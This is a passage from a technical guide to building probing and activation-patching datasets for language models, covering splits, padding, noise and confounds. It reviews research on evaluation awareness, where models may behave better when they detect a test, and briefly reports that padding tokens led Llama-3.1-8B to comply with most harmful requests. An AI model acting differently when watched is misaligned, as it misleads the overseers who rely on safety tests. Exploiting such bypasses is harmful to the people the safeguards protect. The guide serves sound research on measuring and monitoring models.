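The token position should also stay the same between training and test. Yen trained a probe on the last token of prompts that contradict what the model knows, then applied it to the last token of claims the model had written. Only some of those claims ended in a year. Yen did not analyse the change of position, but it may be another reason why the probe's AUROC varied widely from layer to layer.

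The distance between the slot and the read-out position can matter too, since the model has to carry information across it. A component that seems to handle syntax might simply move information over that many words. To check this, Kumon and Yanaka added a world-knowledge control with prompts like "Paris is the capital of", which have a similar distance between the relevant word and the prediction. The pattern of important components differed clearly from the one they found for "who", which makes the distance explanation unlikely.

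### Does the model understand the prompts?

A failed probe is weak evidence about what a model represents if the model cannot understand the prompts. The designer can test whether it understands them by adding a question after the full stop, such as "Does that sentence contain a word that means *false*?" Since the question comes later, it does not change the activation at the full stop, as long as the full stop is still tokenized the same way.

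Such checks can remove most of a dataset. Zhang and colleagues started with 1,984 pairs and kept 337. The model had to give the right answer for both sentences in a pair, and still do so when the researchers replaced its activations with the approximate reconstructions their method uses. *What's in a Name?* required the probability of the answer to fall by more than 0.1 when the whole drug name was invented.

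After filtering, the result covers only prompts the model handles well. Filtering can also unbalance a crossed design, for example if the model fails mostly on "false" prompts with buildings. The designer should set the rule before seeing any probe results, report how many prompts it removed from each cell, and drop whole pairs rather than single prompts.

### Who or what writes the sentences

With four templates and six word sets, a person can write every component and read every prompt. Writing them by hand is best at this scale because the writer can notice that "right" also means a direction, or that "Under shed someone typed false" is odd English. This becomes impractical at a few hundred prompts, and one person's sentences tend to resemble each other.

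Templates are the easiest way to fill a crossed design evenly, but the probe's data then repeats the same few frames. Kumon and Yanaka drew words from a vocabulary of 4,275 items, so the content varied widely, but each construction had only two templates.

A language model can write more varied sentences, but they then have to be checked for the intended property. In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) needed pairs with the same meaning but different structure, such as active and passive. BLiMP's pairs contrast grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, so they could not use them directly. Instead, they had Qwen3.5-9B write new pairs for 14 constructions, giving it words from BLiMP's vocabulary to keep the wording diverse. A program that converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning then checked that the two versions agreed. The pairs covered five subject areas, from finance to fiction,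 so that topic would cancel out in the average.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, describe a fuller generate-and-audit pipeline. They wanted groups of sentences that share one property, such as meaning or grammatical form, while other things vary. For each of five properties, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 150 starting sentences and 50 relatives of each. The work went in rounds:

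1. A script rejected text with the wrong length, duplicates or too little variety. For three of the properties, the 50 relatives needed at least 12 different three-word openings, and no more than eight could share one.
2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, checked whether the sentences were natural and really shared the property.
3. The first model rewrote whatever had failed, using the auditor's comments, for up to five rounds. If a group still failed, the pipeline replaced its starting sentence and began again.

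The pipeline rejected at least 29,780 sentences to produce 38,250. More than half of the rejects (16,048) came from the groups that share a grammatical form, where no content word of the starting sentence could recur. The groups that share a discourse context had only 27 rejects. That low count could mean that the task was easy or that the auditor missed errors, and two models from the same family may well miss the same ones. Finally, Wu and Khosla checked ten random examples per property by hand and found no faults, but with so small a sample, the error rate for a property could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence).

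Human checks should cover each type of prompt separately, because a high overall figure can hide low agreement on one type. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models understand what a construction implies, for example that "kicked at the ball" leaves open whether the kick hit the ball. GPT-5 filled in the templates, and three people judged each of 896 items. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.65% of items overall, but on only 67.86% of the "kicked at" items.

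Filters can also remove good material. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) had GPT-4o write 500 pairs of word-association lists for each contrast and kept about 165. One filter removed near-synonyms of the target word to avoid giving the answer away. For "honest", it deleted "truthful", which is a good clue, so *AutoLexSteer* dropped the filter. A sample of the rejects is worth reading to catch such mistakes.

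The remaining option is to edit sentences that people wrote. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Transformers via Treebank Querying* (Gallagher, 2025) describes a tool that searches grammatically annotated text for a construction and swaps one word for a form of the same word with one feature changed, such as number or case. The sentences have the structure of real language, and the method works in any language with such annotations. But the changed form can sometimes be grammatical too. After the German for "I believe that he the book", the singular verb "liest" (reads) is correct, but so is "lesen" if "muss" follows ("lesen muss", must read). Gallagher also warns about pairs like "jog" and "jogs" when the tokens of the shorter word are the first tokens of the longer one. If each word is scored by multiplying its token probabilities, "jogs" can never score higher than "jog".

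Editing also creates a problem for probes, because the original may have been in the model's training data, while the edited version almost certainly was not. If every original is in one class, a probe could learn to recognise familiar text instead of the property being tested. The designer can avoid this for a property like grammatical number, though not for grammaticality, by editing as many singular originals as plural ones.

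### Counterbalancing

Some features of a prompt have no neutral value, such as which word comes first or which person is the giver. Counterbalancing means using each arrangement equally often with each label. In the running example, the label word comes first in two templates and last in the other two, and every template appears equally often with "true" and "false" words.

An example from Oba and Sugawara shows why the names need to be swapped. In one item, Gianna leaves Nancy with a receipt, and the question is who provided it. A model that prefers the name Gianna answers correctly without understanding the sentence. When the names are swapped, the model still chooses Gianna, which is now wrong. It scores 100% on the originals, 0% on the swaps and 50% overall, so the two arrangements need separate scores, as the cells of a crossed design do.

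Oba and Sugawara tracked the gap between the two arrangements during the training of OLMo-2 models. The gap started small, grew and then shrank, most clearly for common nouns like "teacher" and "student". Kumon and Yanaka counterbalanced their patching experiments by using each sentence in a pair once as the source of the activations and once as the recipient.

### Splitting by template and by word

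Shuffling all the prompts and setting some aside, a common way to get test data, works badly with minimal pairs because the prompts share so much text. In the set of 96 prompts that the templates and word sets above produce, each label word occurs in eight prompts. If the designer puts a random half into training, the chance that a given test prompt's label word is missing from the training data is less than 1%, so a probe that has merely memorised 12 words would do very well on the test.

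Leakage can also push accuracy down. Yen's data came in pairs, one text that conflicted with the model's knowledge and one that did not. A random split often divided a pair between training and test, so the probe was tested on texts that were nearly identical to training texts but had the opposite label. At one layer, accuracy was 24.4%, far below chance. Keeping both texts of each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 56%.

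Even when each pair stays whole, the same word can appear in both the training and test data. *Learning to Read Out* first divided its vocabulary by token, which could put "dog" in training and "Dog" in the test, and then repeated the analysis with all forms of a word on one side. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) also kept all forms of a word on one side when dividing pairs of related words. If "body" and "leg" are in training, "bodies" and "legs" cannot be in the test, and any pair with one word on each side must be dropped. Fixed word sets avoid that loss because all the words in a set stay on the same side. Zhang and colleagues divided 280 nouns into 70 blocks of four, with no noun in two blocks.

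Training and test sets also need separate templates, but separating them does not make an easy contrast informative. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) kept the templates apart when they probed for gender in pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Their probes still had an AUROC of about 1 because the pronoun reveals the gender.

### The 96 prompts

Two labels, two distractor values, four templates and six word sets make 2 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 96 prompts. Holding out template 4 and word sets 5 and 6 divides them into four groups:

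| Group | Templates | Word sets | Prompts | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–3 | 1–4 | 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 | No linear direction fits even these prompts |
| New template only | 4 | 1–4 | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 | The direction depends on the frame |
| New words only | 1–3 | 5–6 | 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 | The direction depends on particular words, or on "in-" |
| Both new | 4 | 5–6 | 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 | The direction does not survive both changes at once |

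The last factor of 4 in each product is the number of combinations of label and distractor, so every group contains all four in equal numbers.

If the probe passes on the new template but fails on the new words, it has probably learned a list of words, and the claim that the model groups words by meaning has no support. If it passes on the new words but fails on the new template, the direction generalises across words but is tied to the sentence frames, and the designer should write more frames before claiming anything general. If it passes each test alone and fails only when both the template and the words change, each change may be reducing the margin a little, which would be visible in the raw scores before it affected accuracy.

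Kumon and Yanaka's harder test set had a new template and entirely new vocabulary. Plain activation patching gave much the same results as before, but a method that learns a direction from training pairs did far worse. They conclude, convincingly, that the learned direction had overfitted. But because the test set changed both the template and the vocabulary at once, we can't tell which of them the direction had overfitted to.

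The group with both changes comes closest to testing the claim, but it has only eight prompts, so a single error lowers accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Rotating through different splits helps somewhat. Four templates and three separate pairs of word sets give 12 possible splits, and each of the 96 prompts falls into this group in exactly one of them. The results from different splits are not independent, because they reuse the same few templates and words.

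### A checklist before reading any activation

1. Count the prompts in every cell, in the whole set and in each group of the split.
2. Print the tokens of one finished prompt per template, and look for a doubled start token.
3. Compare the word boundaries within every pair, not just the totals.
4. Confirm that the read-out token is identical in all prompts and comes after every slot.
5. Search for duplicates and for words that occur in more than one word set, including plurals and capitalised forms.
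6. Check that order, names and other arrangements are equally common under each label, and that prompt length does not predict the label.
7. Give a sample from every cell to someone who did not write the prompts, without the labels, and record agreement cell by cell.
8. Put the comprehension question to the model, remove the pairs that fail, and repeat the first count.
9. Write down the split, the read-out position, the rule for choosing a layer and the exclusions, then freeze the file.

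## Padding prompts and adding noise

The 96 prompts vary because they combine four templates with six word sets. Marks's four two-word prompts lacked this variety, so Shah suggested putting random sentences in front of them. This padding gives a spread of results to compare an effect against. It also moves the key words away from the start of the prompt, where activations are unusual. Researchers add noise to destroy the information in a word before an activation patching experiment.

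### What random prefixes add

A model computes the same activations every time it runs on the same prompt. "True banana" and "false banana" therefore give a single difference vector, with nothing to compare its size to. A linear probe can separate any two distinct points, so perfect accuracy on these two prompts is also uninformative. If the researcher puts 100 different sentences before each prompt, each prompt gives a cloud of 100 activations, and the researcher can compare the gap between the clouds with their width. Adding random noise to the activations would also produce clouds, but the comparison would be meaningless because the researcher would have chosen their width.

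Putting a thousand different prefixes before "true" and "false" still tests only one pair of words. Suppose the difference for one prefix and one word pair is δ + w + e, where δ is the effect of the meaning, w is anything specific to that word pair (such as how common the words are) and e is anything specific to the prefix. Averaging over a thousand prefixes shrinks e almost to zero but leaves w unchanged, so the effective sample size for a claim about meaning is far smaller than a thousand. Averaging out w requires more word pairs.

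### Shared and independent prefixes

A researcher can put the same sentence before both members of a pair or draw a new sentence for each. Let x be the score of the "true" prompt along some fixed direction and y the score of the "false" prompt. Across prefixes, both scores have variance σ². If the two prompts share a prefix, their scores have a correlation ρ, and

Var(x − y) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

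The mean difference over n pairs then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With independent prefixes, the correlation ρ is zero and the variance is 2σ²/n. At ρ = 0.9, 20 shared-prefix pairs give as precise an estimate as 200 independent ones. If σ is 1, both have a standard error of 0.1, compared with 0.32 for 20 independent pairs.

The correlation is high when a prefix moves both scores by about the same amount. The figure of 0.9 is only an example, and the researcher should compute the actual correlation from the data. Sharing prefixes also stops any feature of the padding from varying with the label and keeps the two prompts aligned for patching.

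Sharing prefixes makes the mean difference more precise without making the classes easier to separate. If "true" raises the score by 0.5σ, ρ is 0.9 and the scores are normally distributed, a "true" prompt scores higher than its partner about 87% of the time, but higher than a random "false" prompt only about 64% of the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.64, which is the relevant figure for a probe that will run on single prompts.

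Prompts with the same prefix should all be in the same set, either training or test, for the same reason that Yen had to keep pairs together.

### When the prefix changes the effect

A mean difference of 0.5 could come from a difference of 0.5 after every prefix, or from a difference of +2 after half of the prefixes and −1 after the rest. In the second case, the prefix and the property interact, which the mean doesn't show. Plotting the difference for each prefix would reveal the interaction.

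The effect of padding can depend strongly on its content, so an average over different kinds of padding can be misleading. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) put the same text of up to 1,000 tokens before both sentences of BLiMP pairs. Unrelated Wikipedia text had a negligible effect on how often GPT-2 and five OPT models preferred the grammatical sentence. Grammatical sentences of the same type as the pair raised this accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, while ungrammatical sentences of the same type lowered it by more than 70 points in the largest model.

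Those results concern model outputs, but directions in activations can be just as sensitive. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction in Gemma 3 that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers put scripted conversations before the questions, such as one about whether the model is conscious. The direction still separated answers to basic science questions in roughly the same way, but it reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, so that non-factual answers scored higher. Random padding would probably have missed this, because random sentences are rarely about the same subject as the prompt. Some prefixes should therefore be related to the prompt. For the banana dataset, one could be a sentence about a true-or-false quiz.

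Irrelevant padding can also affect a probe's output. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how truth probes respond to a sentence placed before the statement being judged. In Llama-2-7B, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often changed the probe's output about as much as a relevant premise did. These probes were trained on statements without premises and responded only weakly even to relevant ones, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. When the training data included premises, irrelevant text had roughly 40% to 80% of the effect of a relevant premise. A probe that will be used on statements in context should be trained on padded prompts.

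### The first position

In most current models, a few entries of the activation at the first position are several orders of magnitude larger than normal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how these "massive activations" arise. Attention layers normally mix information from several tokens, but the first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. This moves its vector towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward layers greatly amplify. The large values stay in the residual stream until near the last layer.

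Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary item in the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of items produced massive activations. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length, which shrinks the other entries to almost nothing, so different first tokens have nearly identical representations in the layers that follow. The effect is undisputed, but *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) challenges how widely this account of the amplification applies and attributes the amplification to a single entry of the vector that enters the feed-forward layer.

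This is a good reason to pad the banana prompts. Some tokenizers, such as those of Qwen2 and Pythia, don't add a start token, so without padding, "true" would be in the first position. Removing the start token from other models' prompts doesn't avoid the problem. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) moved the start token to position 16 in three models. Massive activations then appeared at position 16 but also remained at position 1, though those at position 1 were much weaker in Mistral.

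Full stops can have the same problem. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found massive activations at "Summer" and the first full stop, but not the second, in the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." Without padding, the running example is read out at its first full stop. This does not always spoil a probe, since Marks and Tegmark got good results at the full stop in LLaMA-2-13B. Researchers can check for the problem by comparing the length of the read-out vector with the lengths of its neighbours. If it is many times longer, one complete sentence of padding may fix the problem. An analysis that averages activations over all positions should leave out the first position, since its activation could dominate the average.

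### What to pad with, and where

Natural sentences are the best default because models routinely process such text. They can come from a corpus such as Wikipedia, or a language model can write them, as LLaMA did for Marks's test. A model can generate any amount of text, but it can become repetitive. With either source, the researcher should remove sentences that contain a label or distractor word. Using the same prefixes across classes prevents a stray "false" from being more common in one class, but the word could still interact with the label.

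Random tokens vary the context more than natural text does, but they are probably unlike any input the probe will run on. Schouten and colleagues found that even meaningless text, in their case random characters, can have an effect.

Repeated filler, such as a row of full stops, can itself distort a model's activations. Kiya and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B sequences of one token repeated 64 times, without a start token, and found massive activations at every position. Mixing identical vectors gives the same vector, so the model processes each token as if it were the first. Inserting a different token ended the effect for the positions after it. Mistral and Pythia showed the effect less consistently. GPT-2 should also differ because it adds a different learned vector at each position, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) points out. A start token may not prevent the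 problem if the run is long. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLaMA-2's first attention layer barely distinguishes a single token from the same token repeated 500 times after a start token and a short prefix.

Filler also changes how well models answer questions. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted between 16 and 8,192 spaces, newlines, tabs, full stops, dashes or pad tokens into multiple-choice questions. The right amount raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to 12.4 percentage points, perhaps because the extra positions let it do more computation. Beyond 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost all cases, close to guessing. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compared types of filler in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model scored 59.1%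 on a general-knowledge test without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. Whitespace caused no such drop at 2,048 tokens, so a few dozen spaces may well be harmless.

Filler text usually belongs at the start of the prompt, where it does not increase the distance between the key word and the read-out position. It should not come last when the model has to answer a question. Jang and colleagues got better results on mathematics problems when they put filler before the final "Answer:" than when they put it after, where the model tends to predict more filler.

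### Pad tokens and masks

Software usually runs prompts together in batches, and all prompts in a batch must have the same length. It fills out the shorter ones with a special pad token and supplies an attention mask, which marks the positions the model should ignore. If the mask is correct, the pad tokens don't affect the other positions.

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 unmasked pad tokens before prompts in ten chat models and measured the cosine similarity between the activations with and without them. Similarity fell most in the two Llama-2 models and two small Qwen models, and hardly changed in the Gemma models. The drop was similar for the "refusal direction", the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The two groups of prompts mostly remained about as distinct as before, so a new probe might still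 separate them, but one fitted without pad tokens could point in the wrong direction. Padding also changed the outputs. When asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B gave a normal answer with four pad tokens, an empty one with eight and gibberish with sixteen. With 128 pad tokens, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 77.5% of harmful requests, most of which it had refused without them.

Some software treats pad tokens as ordinary input unless the researcher passes it a mask. If the pad tokens are on the right, a short prompt ends in a pad token, and a script that records the last activation will record the wrong one. To test for both errors, the researcher can run a short prompt alone and then in a batch with a longer one. The activations at the read-out position should be the same apart from rounding.

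Masking is less suitable for testing the effect of length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) put masked tokens between the evidence and the question, so that only the distance between them changed. With 30,000 masked tokens, the performance of Llama-3 and Mistral fell by at least 7.9%, which the paper attributes to length itself. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* objects that masked tokens in the middle of a prompt leave a kind of gap in the position numbers that never occurs in training. In its retrieval test with 32,000 tokens of filler, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. This is strong evidence against using masked text as a length control. The objection doesn't apply to pad tokens at the start of a prompt, because they leave no gap between the real tokens.

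### Corrupting a prompt: noise or a matched word

Activation patching often compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one, in which the researcher has removed or changed the key information. One way to corrupt a prompt is to add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, which are the vectors the model starts with. Meng and colleagues popularized this method in 2022, using it to find where GPT-2 XL processes facts. The noise's standard deviation is usually three times that of the embeddings. The other method, symmetric token replacement, swaps in a similar word or phrase with the same number of tokens, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". In the running example, this means replacing "true" with "false".

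In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), "noising" means copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, and "denoising" means the reverse. Despite the names, neither requires random noise.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with replacing tokens on the same tasks. For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls facts. With token replacement, this peak almost disappeared. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

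A second experiment suggested why. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the answer from earlier in the sentence, and in 500 clean prompts they gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made them attend to "John", which was then the correct answer. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the heads that normally direct this copying. On a scale where 1 is the clean run's preference for the correct name, this brought the model to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise.

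They concluded that noise probably gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data and so disrupts more than the information in question. In some arithmetic tasks, though, token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise. They recommended replacing tokens wherever possible and using noise only when no suitable word of the same length exists. They did not claim that results from noise are false.

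The two methods also measure different things. Changing "true" to "false" keeps what the words have in common, such as being adjectives about correctness, so patching finds the components that distinguish the two words. Noise removes both the shared information and the difference, so it may highlight components that only detect what kind of word is present.

Practice has varied since then. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) limits its patching to replaced or misspelled words and drops prompts whose token count changes. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) introduces a noise-free method for models that take both images and text. But *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) still uses Gaussian noise at three standard deviations.

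Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful recent comparison in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a particular three-word Latin phrase. The phrase has no natural counterpart, so they replaced its token embeddings with those of random common words such as "the" and "of". They compared this with Gaussian noise on the same 30 prompts, so that differences between prompts would not affect the result. In a separate check of ten outputs, noise had produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in six.

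Kulumba and colleagues then restored the clean activation at the last position and measured how much of the preference for French returned. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the results with noise and with common words agreed to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, 1% of the preference returned with noise and 47% with common words. After layer 3, the model still has to collect information from the other tokens of the phrase, which the noise had ruined. Noise made the effect look smaller here but made an effect look larger in Zhang and Nanda's factual recall test, so there is no simple correction for it. If a result depends on early layers, the researcher should check it with a second method of corruption.

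### Choosing padding or noise

| Purpose | Suitable padding or noise | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a spread against which to judge a difference | Varied natural sentences, each placed before every prompt in the crossed design | The difference changes sign or forms two clusters across prefixes |
| Checking that a direction holds in context | Some unrelated prefixes and some on the same subject as the prompt | The direction weakens or reverses after related text |
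| Avoiding the first position and the first full stop | The usual start token and one complete sentence | The read-out vector is many times longer than its neighbours |
| Making prompts equally long | Natural text at the start, kept as short as possible | The model answers the comprehension question worse than without padding |
| Running prompts of different lengths together | Masked pad tokens on the left | A prompt has different activations alone and in a batch |
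| Corrupting a word that has a counterpart | The counterpart, with the same number of tokens | Word boundaries shift, or the model does not give the counterpart's answer |
| Corrupting a word that has no counterpart | Several random common words, with Gaussian noise as a second check | The model writes gibberish, or the two methods disagree about a layer |

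## Finding cues that vary with the label by accident

In word sets 1 to 4 of the running example, the "false" word is always one or two letters longer than the "true" word. Ranking these eight words by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.75. Matching the prompts by token count does not remove this cue. Sets 5 and 6 happen to have words of equal length, so a probe that relied on length would fail on them. Larger datasets contain more such cues, and a designer who doesn't search for them will probably miss some.

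### Eight common confounds

| Confound | How it comes to follow the label | Check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Some words occur mostly in one class | Train a classifier on word counts alone | Use the same words in both classes, or test on words absent from training |
| Length | One class needs more words | Train a classifier on length alone, in characters and in tokens | Match the two length distributions |
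| Format | One class has answer options or headings | Rewrite one class in the other's format and see whether the scores change | Include every format under each label |
| Register | One class is formal and the other casual | Change the register and nothing else | Include both registers under each label |
| Topic | The classes are about different subjects | Test on a topic absent from training | Use the same topics under each label |
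| Negation | "Not" is more common in one class, or never occurs at all | Score affirmative and negated sentences separately | Include equal numbers of both under each label |
| Answer leakage | Prompts in one class contain the answer or part of it | Search for filled-in answers and compare results with and without them | Delete the answers |
| Source | Each class comes from its own dataset or writer | Test on a source that supplies both classes | Build both classes from one source, with the same writer or rewriting model |

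Some of these checks need only a small set of extra prompts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for harmful requests on harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them. For register and length, the web page *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* lists 1,000 pairs of answers that differ in formality and 994 that differ in wordiness. If a probe for some other property gives the two answers in these pairs clearly different scores, it is partly tracking register or length.

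Another check, which needs no new prompts, is to train a probe on the embeddings of the read-out token. If that token is the same in every prompt, its embedding contains nothing about the label, so the probe must be at chance. When *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* read its sentences at the last word instead of the full stop, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.5 to an average of 0.534 across six models. This leak was small in the embeddings but distorted the results in later layers, where a single direction seemed to capture almost everything a full linear probe could. In GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each embedding, the same check would also reveal differences in prompt length between labels.

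### Baselines that use only the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts the label from the prompt without using the model being studied. The simplest version uses only the prompt's length. A bag-of-words version counts words and ignores their order, often with TF-IDF weighting, which gives less weight to words that occur in most texts.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) ran such a baseline on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Each of its 790 questions has a correct and an incorrect answer. Their classifier used only six features of the answer, covering negation, hedging, length and variety of wording, without using the question. It separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.715, which fell to 0.592 without the negation features. Negation helps identify correct answers here because they often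 deny a misconception. In HaluEval QA, a dataset of accurate and made-up answers, the same features gave an AUROC of 0.973, largely because the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the accurate ones.

A high baseline shows that a probe could have used the cue. Testing whether it did requires prompts in which the cue predicts the wrong label. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on several models' representations of the TruthfulQA answers. They also had a language model write 131 questions whose false answers had the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer for 63.4% of ordinary new questions but only 26.7% of these 131, so it had relied heavily on style.

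They then pruned TruthfulQA by repeatedly removing the pair that contributed most to the style cues and refitting the six-feature classifier. Once its AUROC fell below 0.53, they put back any pair that did not push it above that limit, which left 476 pairs. After retraining on these pairs, the Llama-based classifier scored 45.0% on the reversed questions, which is close to chance, and one based on SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 42.7% to 63.4%. Retraining on random subsets of the same size did not produce a similar gain. Pruning is therefore worthwhile when rewriting is impractical, but a low baseline covers only the features that someone thought to include. A classifier that never sees the question also cannot detect cues that depend on both the question and the answer, such as answers that repeat a word from the question.

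How much a probe improves on word counts depends on the property it detects. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* found that word and word-pair frequencies alone gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on data about toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. For sentiment, where "not bad" is praise, word frequencies gave 0.83 and the probes 0.97. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the probe also clearly beat a word-frequency classifier when both were trained on synthetic text and tested on other datasets.

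When minimal pairs differ in one word, a bag-of-words baseline can always separate the classes it was trained on. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) notes this about its own pairs of moral and immoral sentences, and relies instead on transfer between different kinds of sentence. On that test, its probes scored 0.85 and the bag-of-words baseline scored 0.60. In the running example, a bag-of-words baseline would score 100% on the new template and 50% on the new words.

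*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for, and compared them with text baselines on ordinary and misleadingly worded requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right on 94.0% of ordinary requests, against 83.3% for word counts. On 220 misleading requests, the figures were 60.5% and 38.6%. The probes' lead doubled, so they must use more than single words. But their accuracy also fell by over 30 points, which suggests that they partly rely on wording, though the misleading requests may just be harder.

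### Evaluation awareness: separating context from format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety tests make them look safer than they are, so researchers have looked for a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. They have usually compared benchmark questions with chat logs, but these also differ in format, length, register, topic and source.

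In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using prompts that crossed context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format were questions from three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The casual deployment prompts were users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite some of these messages as benchmark questions. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning.

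The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user messages a median of 113, so a probe could have separated them by length. Devbunova divided the range of benchmark lengths into 30 bins and, for each bin, drew as many user messages as there were benchmark questions. This gave 1,076 prompts of each kind with nearly the same distribution of lengths. One drawback is that the chosen messages are longer than typical user messages. The matching also equalised characters rather than tokens, so token counts would also be worth comparing.

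A standard probe trained on the two length-matched cells alone, while a crossed probe trained on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
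| ShareGPT messages rewritten by DeepSeek | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe classified prompts by format. It flagged 94.5% of the user messages rewritten with a benchmark structure and none of the conversational evaluation prompts. It flagged almost none of the user messages that DeepSeek made formal without adding that structure, so register was not responsible.

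Answer leakage can create a confound or hide one, and here it made the effect look smaller at first. DeepSeek sometimes filled in an "Answer:" field or added part of a solution, which the real benchmark questions did not contain. The standard probe flagged 55% to 70% of the messages rewritten as multiple-choice questions when these leaks were present, and 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed the leaks.

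### What the crossed probe may be detecting

Devbunova concludes that the crossed probe learned the context. The experiment shows that the probe no longer depends on format alone, but it may have learned something other than context. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT, and neither evaluation cell does. A probe that detects the kind of requests people send to a chatbot would classify all four cells correctly. Authorship is another possible cue, since DeepSeek wrote only deployment prompts. If the split put a user message in the training data and its rewritten version in the test data, the shared content could also have helped the probe.

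Length may also be a cue again, because Devbunova matched it only for the standard probe's training data. Within each format, the evaluation prompts are shorter. The MuTual lines are shorter than the user messages, and the benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten messages.

The perfect score on MuTual raises doubt, because a single opening line, without the rest of the test item, gives a model little reason to suspect a test. Devbunova calls these lines an approximation. By contrast, neither probe flagged any of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers wrote to test how models respond to harmful requests. The model may not recognise those prompts as tests, but in that case a prompt doesn't count as evaluation just because it comes from a benchmark, and the label on the MuTual lines is doubtful too.

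Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) avoided these problems in the training data for *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They computed a difference-in-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and differ only in whether the model is "talking to a real user" or "talking to an AI evaluator". Format, topic and source therefore cannot vary with the label, though the words "user" and "evaluator" do. The direction's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models tested. But the test prompts were real chats and questions from an honesty benchmark, so source again varied with the label. In Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance after them, which looks more like a surface cue than recognition of a test.

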